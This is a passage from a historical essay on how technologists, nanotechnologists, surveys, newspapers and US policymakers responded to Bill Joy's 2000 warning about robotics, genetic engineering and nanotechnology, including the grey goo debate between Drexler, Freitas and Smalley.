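Spice also asked whether machines would find people expendable. Simon answered by describing how the upper classes of slave societies had filled their leisure, including with science. He said nothing about what the machines might do. His view makes good sense for tools, but Joy was asking about machines that would make decisions themselves, and it is not obvious that anyone would control them.

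Gelernter, the Yale computer scientist whom one of Kaczynski's bombs had injured, doubted that thinking machines were close. He argued that a mind is not like software, because nobody can move it from one brain to another. He said a computer would not think until somebody worked out "how to get it to hallucinate", meaning that it would need emotions and dreams as well as reasoning. He also thought computers had only modest effects on the things people care about most, such as families and religion. *Scientific American* described the speakers as mostly "true believers" in machine intelligence, but Gelernter and Reddy, if they believed at all, had heavy reservations.

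Some of the most eminent people in AI heard Joy's warning at these events, but there is no record that any of them began work on making machines safe as a result, though Simon, who was 84, died the following February. The lack of a record is fairly weak evidence about what they thought privately. Hofstadter eventually changed his mind about AI, saying in 2023 that its rapid progress had shaken some of his "core beliefs", according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

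## Published replies from technologists and nanotechnologists

Between 2000 and 2004, several of Joy's critics answered him in print, at greater length than a panel allowed. Most wrote about relinquishment or grey goo. Few said much about superhuman machines, and those who did mostly argued that these would not arrive soon.

### Society as a brake

Brown and Duguid thought Joy had studied the technologies and left out the society around them. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid studied the social side of information technology at Berkeley. They begin with R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that households would soon get heat, light and power from their own supply of uranium-235. He also expected reactors the size of a typewriter to run family cars, though he thought most people would prefer a family rocket. Langer admitted that nobody had worked this out yet,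 but said "the difficulties are difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about a hundred. Costs, protests, regulators, military interests and unforeseen engineering problems got in the way, and nobody could have predicted them from the physics.

Their other main example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought these crops would inevitably spread. Within a few years, European campaigners and regulators had put up legal barriers, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and a large grain company was rejecting carloads that might contain a modified corn called StarLink. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, and the cleanup was costing it hundreds of millions.

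Both are good examples of how forecasts go wrong, but they concern products. A household reactor or a modified seed needs investors, permits and customers, so society has many chances to refuse it, whereas somebody who wants to release a plague needs none of these. StarLink is a slightly awkward example because it got into other people's grain without their consent. Langer had foreseen that uranium might reach "eccentrics and criminals". Governments could keep it from them because it was rare and hard to process, which is the protection Joy expected to disappear.

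Brown and Duguid give a better answer to the threat of a lone attacker in their discussion of replication. They argue that replication depends on the environment. Kudzu and an invasive seaweed spread wildly where conditions suit them and nothing eats them, but a virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. People can also change the conditions, as they did with sanitation, hand washing and the reporting of infectious diseases. All this would help contain an engineered plague after its release. The dispute is over whether it would be enough, and on that point Brown and Duguid mostly assert their conclusion. They concede in a note that isolated individuals like Kaczynski can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole".

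They did not want people to ignore Joy. They called for new institutions like those Americans had founded in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb, and they hoped his warning would help prevent what he predicted by making people act.

### Who would obey a ban

Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy about much less, though he objected to Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public because other commentators were so sure the technologies were impossible. He attributed the attention Joy was getting to Joy's standing as a technologist, and compared it with the stir when the financier George Soros mildly criticized capitalism.

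Kurzweil argues that a ban on nanotechnology would fail because there was no single project to cancel. Many separate groups were making things smaller for different reasons. If the law-abiding ones stopped, the work would continue underground, and only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise. But he also quotes Kaczynski, with approval, on how modern technologies depend on one another, so that progress in medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics and computing. If that is true, a few outlaws cut off from suppliers and colleagues should make slow progress, and a ban might delay an assembler for a long time. Kurzweil's argument against a ban is much stronger for engineered germs, which a small laboratory might be able to make.

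Kurzweil gave two examples of fine-grained relinquishment. Engineers would give up machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment and machines that carry their own instructions for copying. In practice, the second rule means using Merkle's broadcast architecture. He also wanted regulators, technical defences, and computer-assisted police surveillance. Joy's proposal was less sweeping than Kurzweil made it sound, since Joy wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies". But Joy never said which ones, while Kurzweil at least offered two rules that an engineer could follow. Neither rule concerns intelligence. In his summary of Joy's essay, Kurzweil asks who could count on robots cleverer than people to stay friendly, but he doesn't say what anyone should give up to avoid that risk.

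He took some comfort from computer viruses because he estimated their damage at well under 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that people would defend themselves much harder against something that did. They probably would, but defenders have learned to handle computer viruses by going through many attacks, and Joy was worried about attacks that would give nobody the chance to learn from them.

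Postrel concentrated on Joy's verification system, which she wrote would have to watch "every garage, every basement, every bathroom" on a planet of six billion potential developers, when the authorities could not find one suspected bomber in the hills of North Carolina. (Kurzweil's police surveillance would have some of the same trouble.) Her more original point was that people need many ways to recover from danger, since nobody can foresee or prevent every one. The United States gave up biological weapons, as Joy said, but it kept its Centers for Disease Control and went on vaccinating its soldiers. That is a fair correction to Joy's favourite precedent, and resilience is a sensible policy for epidemics. But Postrel set aside "the killer robots" in a parenthesis, and resilience is not much help against machines that outcompete people.

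Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the magazine *Extropy*, argued that a partial ban would be worse than none. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that only responsible people would stop, leaving the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Freitas and Merkle later reasoned the same way in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, from the premises that attempts to block the research will fail and that they will slow defensive work by responsible groups more than anything else. Joy would have disputed the second premise, because he thought work on defences was itself dangerous.

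More was less careful about Joy's text. He complained that Joy gave the Foresight Institute no credit for planning for the dangers, though Joy mentions that Drexler founded it to prepare society for them. He also wrote that Joy overheard Kurzweil and Moravec in the hotel bar, but the other man was Searle, not Moravec. He sent the reply to the press as a release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), which opens with the claim that Joy "would have us give up our future".

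Kurzweil and More had known the arguments for years, and Brown had run the Xerox research centre where Merkle worked on assemblers. Foresight Institute's *Postrel responds to Bill Joy* reports that even Postrel, a journalist, had attended a gathering of Foresight's members the year before. Their replies are good evidence about the quality of Joy's argument, but little evidence of whether it had reached anyone new.

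### Faster chips and bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, knew many people who took the ideas of Drexler's circle seriously but did not belong to it himself. His *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, the last of which was that computers would soon become the "ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life". Lanier discussed Joy's essay as one version of this fear. The American Prospect (2001), writing about Lanier's manifesto, called Joy's essay the best known of the recent alarms.

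Lanier's distinct point was that software does not improve the way hardware does. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one, though far faster, took all night. Part of the reason is mathematical. If a program has to compare every file with every other, ten times as many files require about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a computer that is ten times as fast takes about ten times as long. Programmers also have to keep building on old code, which makes the problem worse, and large programs tend to break where a natural system would adapt. Lanier expected that if this continued, the future would be "a planet of helpdesks".

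Lanier applied the same doubt to machines that design their own successors, because somebody would first have to write software good enough to start the process. In every system he knew, the parts that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore did not expect a neural network, however large Moore's law made it, to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. By 2026, large neural networks were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Lanier had written, however, that faster chips would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and researchers did have to invent new ways of building and training these networks.

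Lanier reported that "a large number" of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming cataclysm, and that most of his colleagues took the possibility of conscious computers for granted. He moved among well-connected technologists and wanted to show that the belief was widespread, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was roughly right, disbelief did not always explain the silence that disappointed Joy. Lanier also remembered Joy's essay as more alarming about machines than it was. Joy had written only of evolved copies, but in Lanier's summary the machines quickly learn to "reproduce and improve themselves", so some readers evidently read an intelligence explosion into the essay.

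Other computer scientists doubted the forecast. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, in a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He added that people still cannot decide whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. Joy could answer that people don't need to weigh all of a technology's effects to avoid extinction. Brown and Duguid thought that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a 2000 MIT conference on humanoid robots, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people as zero on a scale from zero to five.

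More was the exception, ranking runaway AI with nanotechnology as a serious danger and calling genetic engineering insignificant by comparison. He wrote that a little research would have shown Joy that extropians had already considered "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". He was right that Joy had missed this. His solution was for people to absorb computers into their bodies and organizations so quickly that there would be no separate machines to fear. He didn't explain how people with implants would keep up with a machine that was redesigning itself.

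### How fast grey goo could spread

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* was the first attempt at a systematic calculation of the grey goo risk. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology start-up Zyvex, finished it in April 2000. He begins by referring to recent discussions of AI, genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology, which most likely means Joy's essay. He uses "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the environment. Hal Finney, a member of the extropians' mailing list, found the title "unnecessarily opaque".

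Freitas first asked what would happen if nothing slowed the replicators down, then looked for limits. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to eat living things would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. A swarm descended from one replicator would use up the carbon in every living thing in roughly two hours.

Replicators would depend on living things for both raw material and their main fuel. Ordinary rock contains carbon but too little usable energy, while the plants on a square metre of land store about 10^8 joules, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in an eight-hour day. Scarce elements might slow the copying further. Some published designs for molecular machines use so much sulphur that a replicator could need up to 41 times as long to collect it. After an accidental release in one place, replicators drifting on the wind would need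 about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to about forty minutes.

The most important limit is waste heat. Building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules with the methods Freitas thought likely, and the Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer. If the last doubling of the swarm releases *E* joules and the surface may not exceed a temperature of *T* kelvins, the doubling must take at least

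*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10^7 × *T*^4 − 1.75 × 10^17) seconds.

The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates at that temperature, and the second is the heat it receives from the sun. At 285 kelvins, about 4 degrees warmer than the starting point in this simple model, the difference is about 10^16 watts. Freitas concluded that a swarm that stayed within this limit would need about twenty months. He thought climatologists would notice 4 degrees of warming immediately, and a faster swarm would run hotter and be detected sooner.

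The twenty-month figure looks too long. At 10^16 watts, the swarm would release about 5 × 10^23 joules in that time, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release only 10^23 joules. Replicators living on biomass could not give off more heat than that, and at 10^16 watts they would reach that limit in about four months.

A swarm that did not try to hide could also go much faster. By Freitas's table, its last doubling would take about twelve days if it heated the surface to the boiling point of water, or about three days using the smaller figure for heat. So his analysis shows that nobody could reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days unnoticed, but it does not really refute Drexler's claim that it could be done. A very slow swarm might escape notice, but plants would grow back as fast as it ate them unless it consumed somewhere between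 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass a year.

All these times depend on the heat released per kilogram. Drexler had suggested that very efficient methods might release only a thousandth as much, and the last doubling could then take about a quarter of an hour without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for such a machine, and that one able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be especially inefficient.

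Freitas also thought such a replicator was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing it would take a long, deliberate effort. This weakens Joy's warning about a "simple laboratory accident" but not his warning about a deliberate attack. Defenders would also have to stop the swarm once they had detected it. Freitas assumed they would have molecular machines as advanced as the attacker's, which amounts to an active shield. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy objected to this in late 2000.

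Knowledgeable readers were grateful for Freitas's calculation but not entirely reassured. Foresight Institute's *thinking about nanotech accidents* asked members to read it before their next gathering. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities, but said he had a number of concerns. In another message, a participant pointed out that fighter jets made of diamond-like material and mass-produced nuclear weapons would arrive long before anyone could destroy the biosphere, and added that Freitas could be right in every detail without there being a safe path to nanotechnology.

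### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute drafted safety guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, before Joy's essay appeared, and released a revised version in June 2000. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could follow it by making their machines depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient, or on broadcast instructions. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve.

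Joy mentions Foresight but not its guidelines, which were the closest thing to the professional code he was asking for. Kurzweil used their central rule as his main example of fine-grained relinquishment. Brown and Duguid compared the guidelines to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules for recombinant DNA experiments. But the NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that broke its rules, and Foresight had no such power. Although More approved of the idea, he admitted that "less cautious or less benevolent developers" would ignore it. The rules would therefore have prevented careless accidents, which Drexler and Freitas already thought unlikely, but done little about abuse.

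### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" (*Scientific American*, September 2001), Smalley argued that the whole discussion was unnecessary because nobody could ever build an assembler. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make one mole of a substance, often no more than a spoonful. Assemblers would therefore be useful only in enormous numbers, and the obvious way to get that many is to let them copy themselves. Smalley mentioned Joy's essay in connection with a further fear, which Joy had not predicted, that nanorobots might develop a kind of swarm intelligence and come alive.

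Smalley raised two objections to assemblers and called both fundamental. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, every atom near the site affects the others, so an assembler would have to control many of them at once. It would need many arms, which would themselves be made of atoms, and there would be no room for them all. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom that bonded to an arm well enough to be carried would often fail to detach in the right place.

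Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas, Merkle and Peterson, replied later that year. They said that many reactions involve only two molecules, so a machine could hold one still and bring up the other on a single tip. They conceded that some reactions suffer from sticky fingers but argued that this does not mean all do. Their best example was again the ribosome, which has neither problem. They also pointed out that Drexler had proposed a million operations a second, and that machines working at the billion Smalley assumed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

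Drexler wrote two open letters in 2003 accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them that December. Smalley began by apologizing for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in nanotechnology. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that technology depends on. He asked what kind of chemistry could do the same job without water. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor solvents, but would hold molecules in position mechanically to prevent unwanted encounters between them. Smalley replied that Drexler was living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want" and that simply pushing two molecules together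 does not make them react as intended.

The ribosome is a counterexample to Smalley's claim that the two problems are fundamental, because it is a molecular machine that builds things to a plan. But it does not show that a dry machine could build diamond, let alone a copy of itself. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler had said that a manipulator arm would contain about four million atoms, but not which atoms or how to put them together. Smalley has the stronger case so far on the practical question, since nobody has built an assembler.

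If Smalley was right, grey goo was impossible, but most of Joy's argument still held. Engineered diseases do not need assemblers, and powerful AI turned out not to need them either. The participants in the exchange had no reason to point this out, because they were arguing about chemistry.

### The fear for funding

The technologists who replied to Joy were also arguing about money. The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), describes how scientists and officials behind the new federal nanotechnology programme feared that Joy's essay would turn the public against it. President Clinton had announced the programme less than two months before the essay came out. Its supporters had just watched European consumers reject genetically modified food, and did not want the same to happen to nanotechnology.

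This worry had some basis. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had warned about for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. A law-journal article, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, lists the anti-technology activists Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale among those who had denounced the field, and mentions Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, whose villains are nanorobots. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reports that business leaders worried that unfounded fears would lead the public to reject their products.

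Smalley ended the 2003 exchange on the same subject. In essays he had recently read after a visit, nearly half of the schoolchildren believed that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and most were worried about it. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler disagreed. He thought that long-term dangers were a reason to do more research, and that telling people the machines were impossible only confused the discussion. The law professor Lawrence Lessig was harsher, suggesting in a 2004 *Wired* column that the scientific establishment wanted dangerous nanotechnology treated as fiction for summer films so that the funding could continue.

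### Drexler's change of plan

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that free-roaming assemblers are unnecessary. A desktop factory could instead hold large numbers of tiny machines fixed in place, each doing one simple job and passing its product to the next, until the parts were big enough to handle. Given the right materials and instructions, the factory could make another factory, so production could double repeatedly, as in Drexler's earlier calculation. But none of the machines inside could copy itself, and the factory would be harmless when unplugged.

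This was a change from the floating replicators of 1986, although Drexler had been moving towards factories since the early 1990s. Using factories removes most of the reason to build anything that could escape. Drexler and Phoenix did not claim grey goo was physically impossible, but they thought someone would have to make it deliberately, with considerable effort, and that new weapons and an arms race were more urgent dangers. Joy had feared both accidents and deliberate misuse, so they answered half of his argument. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

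Drexler had some reason to blame Joy for the fame of grey goo. Chemists could ignore Drexler before 2000, but afterwards anyone seeking public money for nanotechnology needed an answer about grey goo, and the simplest was that Drexler was wrong. Smalley's article mentions Joy, and by 2003 Smalley seemed at least as upset about children being frightened as about the chemistry. Joy had also presented Drexler at his most alarming by quoting the 1986 warning without the 1990 correction.

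The chemists had made up their minds about assemblers before Joy's essay was published, as Smalley's 1999 testimony to Congress shows. Even without the essay, a large new programme would have given them a motive to exclude assemblers from their definition of the field. The essay also did not always lead people to link Drexler with the fears it raised, since neither Markoff's article nor the letters in *Wired* mentioned him.

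The essay therefore probably did little damage to the scientific standing Drexler still had. But it gave his opponents a reason to reject him publicly while governments were deciding what to fund, and he spent much of the next four years answering them.

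## Opinion surveys and counts of news coverage

Social scientists began surveying the public about nanotechnology in 2001, so the scientists and officials who feared that Joy's essay would turn people against the field could soon check whether people were turning against it. The survey results don't depend on an editor's selection, as the letters printed in *Wired* do. But the researchers asked mostly about nanotechnology and mostly surveyed the general public, so their results are weak evidence of what people thought about superhuman machines, and even weaker evidence of what computer scientists thought.

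### The "endangered species" question

In a 2001 internet survey, William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation (NSF), asked people whether they agreed with a sentence that *Wired* had printed under the headline of Joy's essay. The original wording was that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotech were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", and Bainbridge changed little except "nanotech" to "nanotechnology". *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg 2005), a review of twenty studies for American science museums, gives the number of respondents as 3,909. Nine percent of them agreed with the sentence. More than 57 percent agreed with another statement, that human beings would benefit greatly from nanotechnology.

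The respondents were volunteers, and the National Geographic Society was one of the survey's sponsors. People who choose to fill in a questionnaire about science probably like science more than most people do. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) excluded volunteer surveys and reviewed only studies that had tried to get a representative sample.

The large number of respondents does not solve this problem. If Bainbridge had picked 3,909 people at random, the margin of error on the 9 percent would have been about one percentage point, but that margin covers only chance variation in who is picked. If people who agreed with the sentence were half as likely as everyone else to take part, the true share would be about 17 percent. For the true share to be 50 percent, they would have to have been only a tenth as likely, which is hard to believe. So the exact figure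 is unreliable, but Joy's warning was very probably a minority view.

The bias partly helps when judging Joy's effect on technologists. Science enthusiasts who were online in 2001 had more in common with *Wired*'s readers than the average American did, and very few of them agreed with the magazine's summary of the essay. Bainbridge concluded that Joy's prognosis had little public support. He worked for one of the main agencies funding nanotechnology research, so he may have welcomed that result, but the figures are clear.

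The question combined three technologies, so someone who feared robots but not nanotechnology could reasonably have answered either way. It also measured agreement rather than the essay's reach, since a person could agree with the sentence without having heard of Joy, or disagree after reading the whole essay.

### Grey goo on a list of risks

In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, of North Carolina State University, conducted the first representative national telephone survey of Americans about nanotechnology, interviewing 1,536 adults. They asked which of five risks was the most important to avoid. According to Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), 32 percent chose the loss of privacy to surveillance, 24 percent an arms race, 19 percent nanoparticles building up inside people, and 14 percent economic disruption and lost jobs. The fewest, 12 percent,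 chose the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots.

If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received about 20 percent, more than the 12 percent who chose grey goo. That figure doesn't measure how many Americans feared nanobots, because people could name only one risk and some may have ranked nanobots second. But anyone who accepted that nanobots might wipe out humanity should have chosen them over tiny spy cameras, unless they thought the danger extremely remote.

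In a second telephone survey that year, Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein asked 706 adults whether they agreed with each of several statements about risk, rather than making them choose among the risks. Sixty percent agreed that nanotechnology might lead to a loss of privacy. Runaway nano-robots again came last, according to Flagg.

The Foresight Institute was delighted with Cobb and Macoubrie's results. Peterson, its president, had long argued that deliberate abuse was a far bigger problem than nanobots getting out of control, and she said that Foresight's messages had "come through loud and clear". It is very unlikely that they had, because 80 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Respondents were probably reacting to a short list of dangers they had just heard for the first time, and spying was the easiest to imagine.

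People did not bring up grey goo unprompted either. In 2002 researchers interviewed 41 groups of visitors at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry. Very few people mentioned fears from science fiction, and some of those who did were joking. Carol Lynn Alpert cited these interviews in *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering* when she called the "Drexler-Joy-Crichton apocalyptic scenarios" a sideshow. Museum visitors, like Bainbridge's volunteers, are a friendly audience for science, and Alpert's museum in Boston was a partner in a federally funded nanotechnology centre. Still, the interviews are a useful check on the telephone surveys because the interviewers did not give visitors a list to choose from.

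### How few people had heard of nanotechnology

Every year from 2006, the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates asked roughly 1,000 American adults how much they had heard about nanotechnology. Besley reports that the share who had heard nothing was 42 percent in 2006 and 2007, 49 percent in 2008 and 37 percent in 2009.

Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008) provides the most detailed survey data for a single year. Hart's interviewers telephoned 1,003 adults in August 2008, more than eight years after Joy's essay. Only 7 percent had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 17 percent had heard some and 26 percent just a little. Awareness was highest among men under 50 and college graduates, but only 36 percent of each group had heard at least some. Computer professionals are a small part of either group and may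 have known much more. Across the public as a whole, so few people had heard much about nanotechnology that only a small share could have absorbed Joy's argument about it from any source.

*Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) compared surveys of about 850 Americans and 15,000 Europeans from late 2002 and early 2003. Half of the Americans and 29 percent of the Europeans thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life within twenty years. Only 4 percent of the Americans and 6 percent of the Europeans thought it would make things worse. The researchers warned against treating these answers as opinions about nanotechnology itself, since most people were judging it by their opinion of technology in general. Among Americans who were optimistic about just two of eight more familiar technologies, such as solar energy and mobile phones, 60 percent were optimistic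 about nanotechnology. Among Europeans, only those who were optimistic about seven of the eight reached a similar level.

Opinions based on so little knowledge are easy to change. In the 2008 poll, 7 percent of adults at first thought the risks of nanotechnology would outweigh the benefits, and nearly half had no view. After interviewers read out a short account of both, the share who thought the risks would be greater rose to 23 percent. Among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology before the poll, it rose from 5 to 29 percent. The officials who worried about a public backlash therefore had reason to, although none had occurred.

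Hart's interviewers read out an account that listed materials that might be harmful to breathe in, damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices as risks, but did not mention self-replication. Bainbridge had included a question about human extinction in 2001, but seven years later Hart's description of nanotechnology's risks reflected neither Drexler's nor Joy's arguments.

Hart also asked about synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, which is close to what Joy feared from genetics. Even fewer people knew about it, and 67 percent had heard nothing. After interviewers explained that man-made organisms might behave in unexpected and harmful ways, 35 percent thought the risks would outweigh the benefits and 28 percent thought the opposite. For nanotechnology, the figures were 23 and 30 percent. People seem to have found engineered life more worrying than tiny materials,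 as several of the scientists who wrote to *Wired* had.

### What nanotechnology scientists feared

The closest thing to a survey of technologists is *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007), which compared the views of American nanotechnology researchers with those of the general public. Besley explains that the team tried to contact every lead author in the United States who had published on nanotechnology in major journals. According to Technology Law Source's *New Nano Public Opinion Poll Published in Nature Nanotechnology* (2007), the team surveyed 363 scientists by mail and 1,015 members of the public by telephone between May and July. Both groups considered the same seven risks: self-replicating robots, pollution, damage to health, unemployment, loss of privacy, an arms race and terrorism.

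In Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey*, the scientists worried most about health, which concerned more than 30 percent of them and 20 percent of the public. New kinds of pollution concerned 20 percent of the scientists and 15 percent of the public. The scientists' greater concern surprised the researchers, because scientists had seen less risk than the public did in nuclear power and genetically modified food. "They're saying 'We don't know,'" Scheufele explained, because nobody had done the research, not because they had found a problem.

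Self-replicating robots came last in both groups. According to a summary by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, about one in ten of the public and one in twenty of the scientists (about 18 of 363) considered them a risk.

The scientists' answers about robots were probably sincere. Scientists have a motive to play down dangers that might threaten their funding, but these scientists were more willing than the public to name pollution and disease, which could also threaten it. Most of them worked on materials, chemistry or devices, and Smalley and others had spent years arguing that assemblers were impossible. The sample also left out anyone who had taken Joy's advice and given up the field.

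The survey is therefore good evidence that Joy and Drexler had not persuaded the people working in nanotechnology. It does not show how many of them had read Joy, although by 2007 it would have been hard to work in the field without hearing of grey goo. It also does not show what they thought of his broader fear of deliberate misuse. Two other risks on the list, terrorism and an arms race, are closer to that fear than runaway robots are, but a terrorist could use nanotechnology in many ways that do not involve a replicator.

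### Grey goo in the newspapers

American newspapers wrote much more about nanotechnology after 1999, but very little of the coverage was about grey goo. Ten Eyck and Hernandez (2009), in *Metaphor Usage in Early Press Coverage of Nanotechnology*, searched an archive of American newspapers and found 75 articles for 1999 and 239 for 2000, more than in the previous fourteen years combined. The annual count had reached 1,490 by 2004.

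The jump in coverage in 2000 coincided with both Joy's essay and President Clinton's announcement of the federal nanotechnology programme, and the yearly totals cannot separate their effects. Coverage also kept growing long after the essay had stopped being news, which fits a growing research budget better than it fits one magazine article.

Ten Eyck and Hernandez read 683 of the articles closely, including every one from before 2000 and about a hundred from each later year. They judged 55 percent of them positive, 40 percent neutral or balanced, and 5 percent negative. They were mainly interested in metaphors, which they found in 225 articles. Reporters usually compared nanotechnology to something small, and 54 of the metaphors involved a human hair. Another 25 involved soccer balls or domes, which certain carbon molecules resemble, and grey goo appeared twice.

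That count understates how often replicators came up. Each metaphor could go into only one category, and tiny robots and machines had a separate category of 40 entries, most of which seem to have been harmless. An article could also describe runaway replication without using the words "gray goo", as Markoff's report on Joy's essay did. The search covered only articles that mentioned nanotechnology, so it would have missed any that discussed Joy's robots alone. Ten Eyck and Hernandez sorted metaphors, not people, so their figures do not include how often reporters mentioned Joy or Drexler.

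Gaskell and colleagues studied where newspapers got their ideas about risk. They collected every substantial article on nanotechnology from 1990 to 2003 in The New York Times (only 110) and the London Independent (only 66). Both papers discussed risks more in 2003 than in 2002. Three sources dominated the increase: Crichton's novel *Prey*, a report by the ETC Group and a speech by Prince Charles. In *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press*, Anderson, Allan and colleagues (2005) also emphasize the prince's April 2003 intervention.

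Joy is not among the three, and by then his essay was three years old. He may still have had an indirect influence, since the essay had helped introduce groups like ETC to the subject. But a newspaper reader in 2003 was more likely to learn about grey goo through a thriller or a member of the royal family than through Joy.

The longer record in Germany looks much the same. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung campaigned intensely on these subjects in the summer of 2000, but this had little effect on how the German press covered nanotechnology over the following years. The country's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) analyzed 1,696 articles from national newspapers and magazines between 2000 and 2007. The German edition of the analysis, *Risikowahrnehmung beim Thema Nanotechnologie*, reports that the coverage concentrated heavily on benefits and that risks made up only a small part.

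Most newspapers hardly covered nanotechnology. A study of leading American and Canadian papers in 2004 found slightly more than one substantial item a month in each. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* quotes Andrew Laing, whose company conducted the study, as saying that the most notable thing about the coverage was "the lack of it".

### Thinking machines

Bainbridge's question is the only one in these surveys that touched on Joy's fear of intelligent machines, and only through the word "robotics". The "self-replicating robots" on the later lists were molecular. The closest thing to a poll of experts comes from the MIT conference on humanoid robots, where participants gave the prospect of robots displacing people zero out of five. They knew how badly their own robots worked, and their answer fits what Holland and Koza told Joy at Stanford.

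Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of New York Times coverage of artificial intelligence and published their results in 2017. According to the summary in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), interest rose markedly after 2009, and the coverage was generally more positive than negative. The Times had reported Joy's warning about superintelligent machines on the day his essay went on sale, about a decade before that rise.

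## Hearings, workshops and law in the United States

In December 2003 the United States adopted a nanotechnology law that mentions self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence that "exceeds human capacity". Both were among Joy's main fears, but his essay's influence on the law was probably limited. His name appears only rarely in the records behind it, and the clauses that sound most like him seem to have come from other people.

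### The National Science Foundation workshop

The first official discussion was an NSF workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology in September 2000, about six months after the essay. Mihail Roco, who led the federal nanotechnology programme, and Bainbridge, the sociologist who later ran the "endangered species" survey, edited the papers and published them in March 2001. This was the government's first volume on the subject, and it included Brown and Duguid's rebuttal to Joy, in which they argued that replication depends on conditions people can change.

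The participants recommended that the NSF's nanotechnology centres also study social and economic effects, according to *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the printed record of a later House Committee on Science hearing. They did not ask for any research to stop.

The NSF invited proposals on societal implications for the 2001 fiscal year but received few and funded none. A review panel at the National Academy of Sciences blamed the way the NSF had set up the competition. Social scientists had to compete for money with physicists and engineers, and no social scientists sat on the committees that judged the proposals. Applicants could also choose from six optional activities, and most preferred something more familiar, such as a test facility. By 2003 the NSF had begun to require a societal component in proposals for some new centres.

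### Joy's name at the 2003 hearing

The House Science Committee held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while considering H.R. 766, a bill to give the nanotechnology programme a permanent legal basis. The four witnesses were Kurzweil; Peterson; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre at Rice University on the biological and environmental effects of nanomaterials; and Langdon Winner, a political theorist who had written about technology for decades.

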